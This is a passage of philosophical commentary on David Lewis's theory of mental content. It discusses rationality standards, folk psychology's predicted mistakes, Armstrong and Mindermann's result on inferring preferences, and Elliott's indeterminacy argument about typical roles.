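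Standards of rationality still wouldn't exclude a dislike of ladders. To do that, an interpreter has to look at more of Karl's behaviour. Suppose that after walking under a ladder by mistake, he puts off a boat trip, refuses to lend his brother money and warns his daughter to be careful. A single belief, that he will have bad luck, would explain all of this. If he merely dislikes being under ladders, the interpreter has to add separate dislikes of boat trips on the same day, of lending money and of letting his daughter take risks. None of these is irrational by itself, but together they make an odd collection. This is a good reason to call him superstitious, but it isn't available to a theory based only on how rational each belief and desire is.

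### Rational enough

Elliott answers more directly on Lewis's behalf. Lewis said only that the correct assignment best rationalises a person's behaviour, not that it makes the person most rational. In a 1993 letter that Elliott quotes, Lewis says that folk psychology first distinguishes between more and less rational people or responses, and then predicts a certain amount of rationality, which need not be the maximum.

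On this view, a person can fall short of ideal rationality in two ways. He may be an exception to folk psychology, perhaps because of a brain injury, or he may be a typical human being, since according to folk psychology such people make mistakes. If it is part of folk psychology that people pick up superstitions from their parents, the interpretation on which Karl fears bad luck can be the better one even though it makes him less rational.

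This answers the charge that Lewis's theory makes everyone perfectly rational. Buchanan and Dogramaci's argument on this side of the dilemma applies to theories that maximise rationality, and Lewis's does not. The argument may still apply to Williams and Pautz, who speak of maximising rationality.

On Elliott's reading, Lewis interprets the kind before the individual, so the two Karls can also have the same evidence and dispositions but different beliefs. Suppose the bold Karl is in a brain state that makes most people take the basket, while the cautious Karl is in one that makes most people leave it at home. If some quirk makes the cautious Karl take it anyway, he can still be cautious. Lewis would therefore reject the premise that a difference in belief requires a difference in the person's own evidence or dispositions. Rejecting it can't help if the two states have the same effects in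 everyone, as they do in Lewis's own proof.

#### What a weaker standard costs

Weaker standards of rationality usually exclude fewer assignments. Suppose Karl values not digging for the buried emeralds at 2 and a green stone at 10. After he hears of stones of other colours next door, his credence in green is 0.1, and he doesn't dig. If he always does what is best, digging can't be worth more than 2 to him, so a stone of another colour can't be worth more than about 1.1. If folk psychology allows him to choose any option within 1 of the best, digging could be worth up to 3 and a stone of another colour up to about 2.2, so the same behaviour is compatible with a wider range of desires.

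However, a standard of near-enough rationality need not tolerate all mistakes equally. Folk psychology can help an interpreter if it predicts particular mistakes. Suppose people typically exaggerate a danger for a while after seeing an accident. If Karl drives slowly for a week after passing a crash, the interpreter can conclude that he temporarily overestimates the risk, not that he has suddenly come to enjoy driving slowly. To use such predictions, the interpreter needs to know which mistakes people typically make. Lewis sketched only part of folk psychology and didn't list the errors it predicts.

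In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann describe an agent as a combination of goals and a way of choosing that turns those goals into behaviour. They prove that if an interpreter knows neither, any goals fit any behaviour, because some way of choosing would produce that behaviour from those goals. The same behaviour could come from a Karl who wants to stay dry and chooses well, or from a Karl who wants to get soaked and always chooses what serves his goals worst. The interpreter can't solve this by preferring the simplest combination, because some of the simplest are absurd, such as a perfectly rational Karl whose only goal is to behave as he does, or a Karl who has no goals and just behaves that way. A sensible account is likely to be more complicated, because it has to describe both his real goals and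 his typical mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an interpreter needs further assumptions about how people choose or what they want, which she can't get from observing their behaviour.

This does not refute Lewis's theory, since folk psychology is supposed to supply such assumptions. But it rules out completing the theory by having an interpreter infer people's goals and characteristic errors together from only their behaviour and a general preference for simplicity.

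### The trouble with what is typical

Elliott argues in *Of Mice and Madmen* (forthcoming in *Philosophical Studies*) that the appeal to typical human beings, as Lewis formulated it, leaves each person's mental states completely indeterminate. This problem differs from the one Lewis proved, in which an interpreter assigns different beliefs and desires to the same brain states. Here the interpreter sorts people's brain states into different groups.

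Elliott imagines six mice with five neurons each. The neurons are of two types, *a* and *b*. One mouse has five *a* neurons, the next has four, and so on down to none. The three mice with mostly *a* neurons behave one way, and the three with mostly *b* neurons behave another way. According to mouse psychology, there are two mental states, each of which typically causes one of these kinds of behaviour. The obvious scheme assigns a mouse the first state if most of its neurons are *a*, and the second otherwise.

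Now suppose "typically" allows one exception. An interpreter can move the third mouse, which has three *a* neurons, into the second group, and move the sixth, which has none, into the first. Each group then contains two mice that behave as the theory predicts and one exception, so the new scheme is as good as the old one. She could instead swap any other pair of mice, one from each group. So there is no fact about which state any particular mouse is in.

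The same method works better in a large population, where one person makes almost no difference to what is typical. Suppose Lennie is in pain and George is not. An interpreter can define a new physical state shared by George and everyone in Lennie's state except Lennie. Almost everyone in the new state still behaves like someone in pain, so the new state occupies the role of pain as well as the original does. On the new scheme, George is in pain and Lennie isn't. The relevant population is very large, because Lewis includes people in nearby possible worlds as well as everyone who ever lives.

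Lewis's account of typical roles needs repair, though Elliott doesn't think this is a reason to abandon functionalism. One option is to prefer schemes with fewer exceptions. This sorts the mice in the obvious way, but it also rules out genuine exceptions. On Lewis's theory, a completely paralysed man can be in pain because his state typically causes wincing and groaning in other people. An interpreter who must minimise exceptions would leave him out of the group of people in pain, since he doesn't wince or groan. Her account of each person would again depend only on that person's own dispositions. The reply about the cautious Karl would also fail, because she could remove his quirk by reclassifying his brain state.

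The other option is to prefer more natural groups of brain states. Having mostly *a* neurons is a simpler condition than having either none or at least four. This would be a new use of naturalness in Lewis's theory, because it concerns which physical states can be mental states, not which contents they can have. It is in slight tension with Elliott's earlier view that naturalness was mostly a distraction.

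It also requires people's brains to be similar enough for natural groups to exist. After an injury, a region of the brain that normally processes sight may start processing another sense instead. If an interpreter insists on a simple description of the states involved in seeing, she may have to say that some people with reorganised brains don't see. Elliott suggests that weighing naturalness against the number of exceptions would plausibly deal with such variation. But the interpreter would still need an objective measure of how natural a brain state is, and no one has given a satisfactory one.
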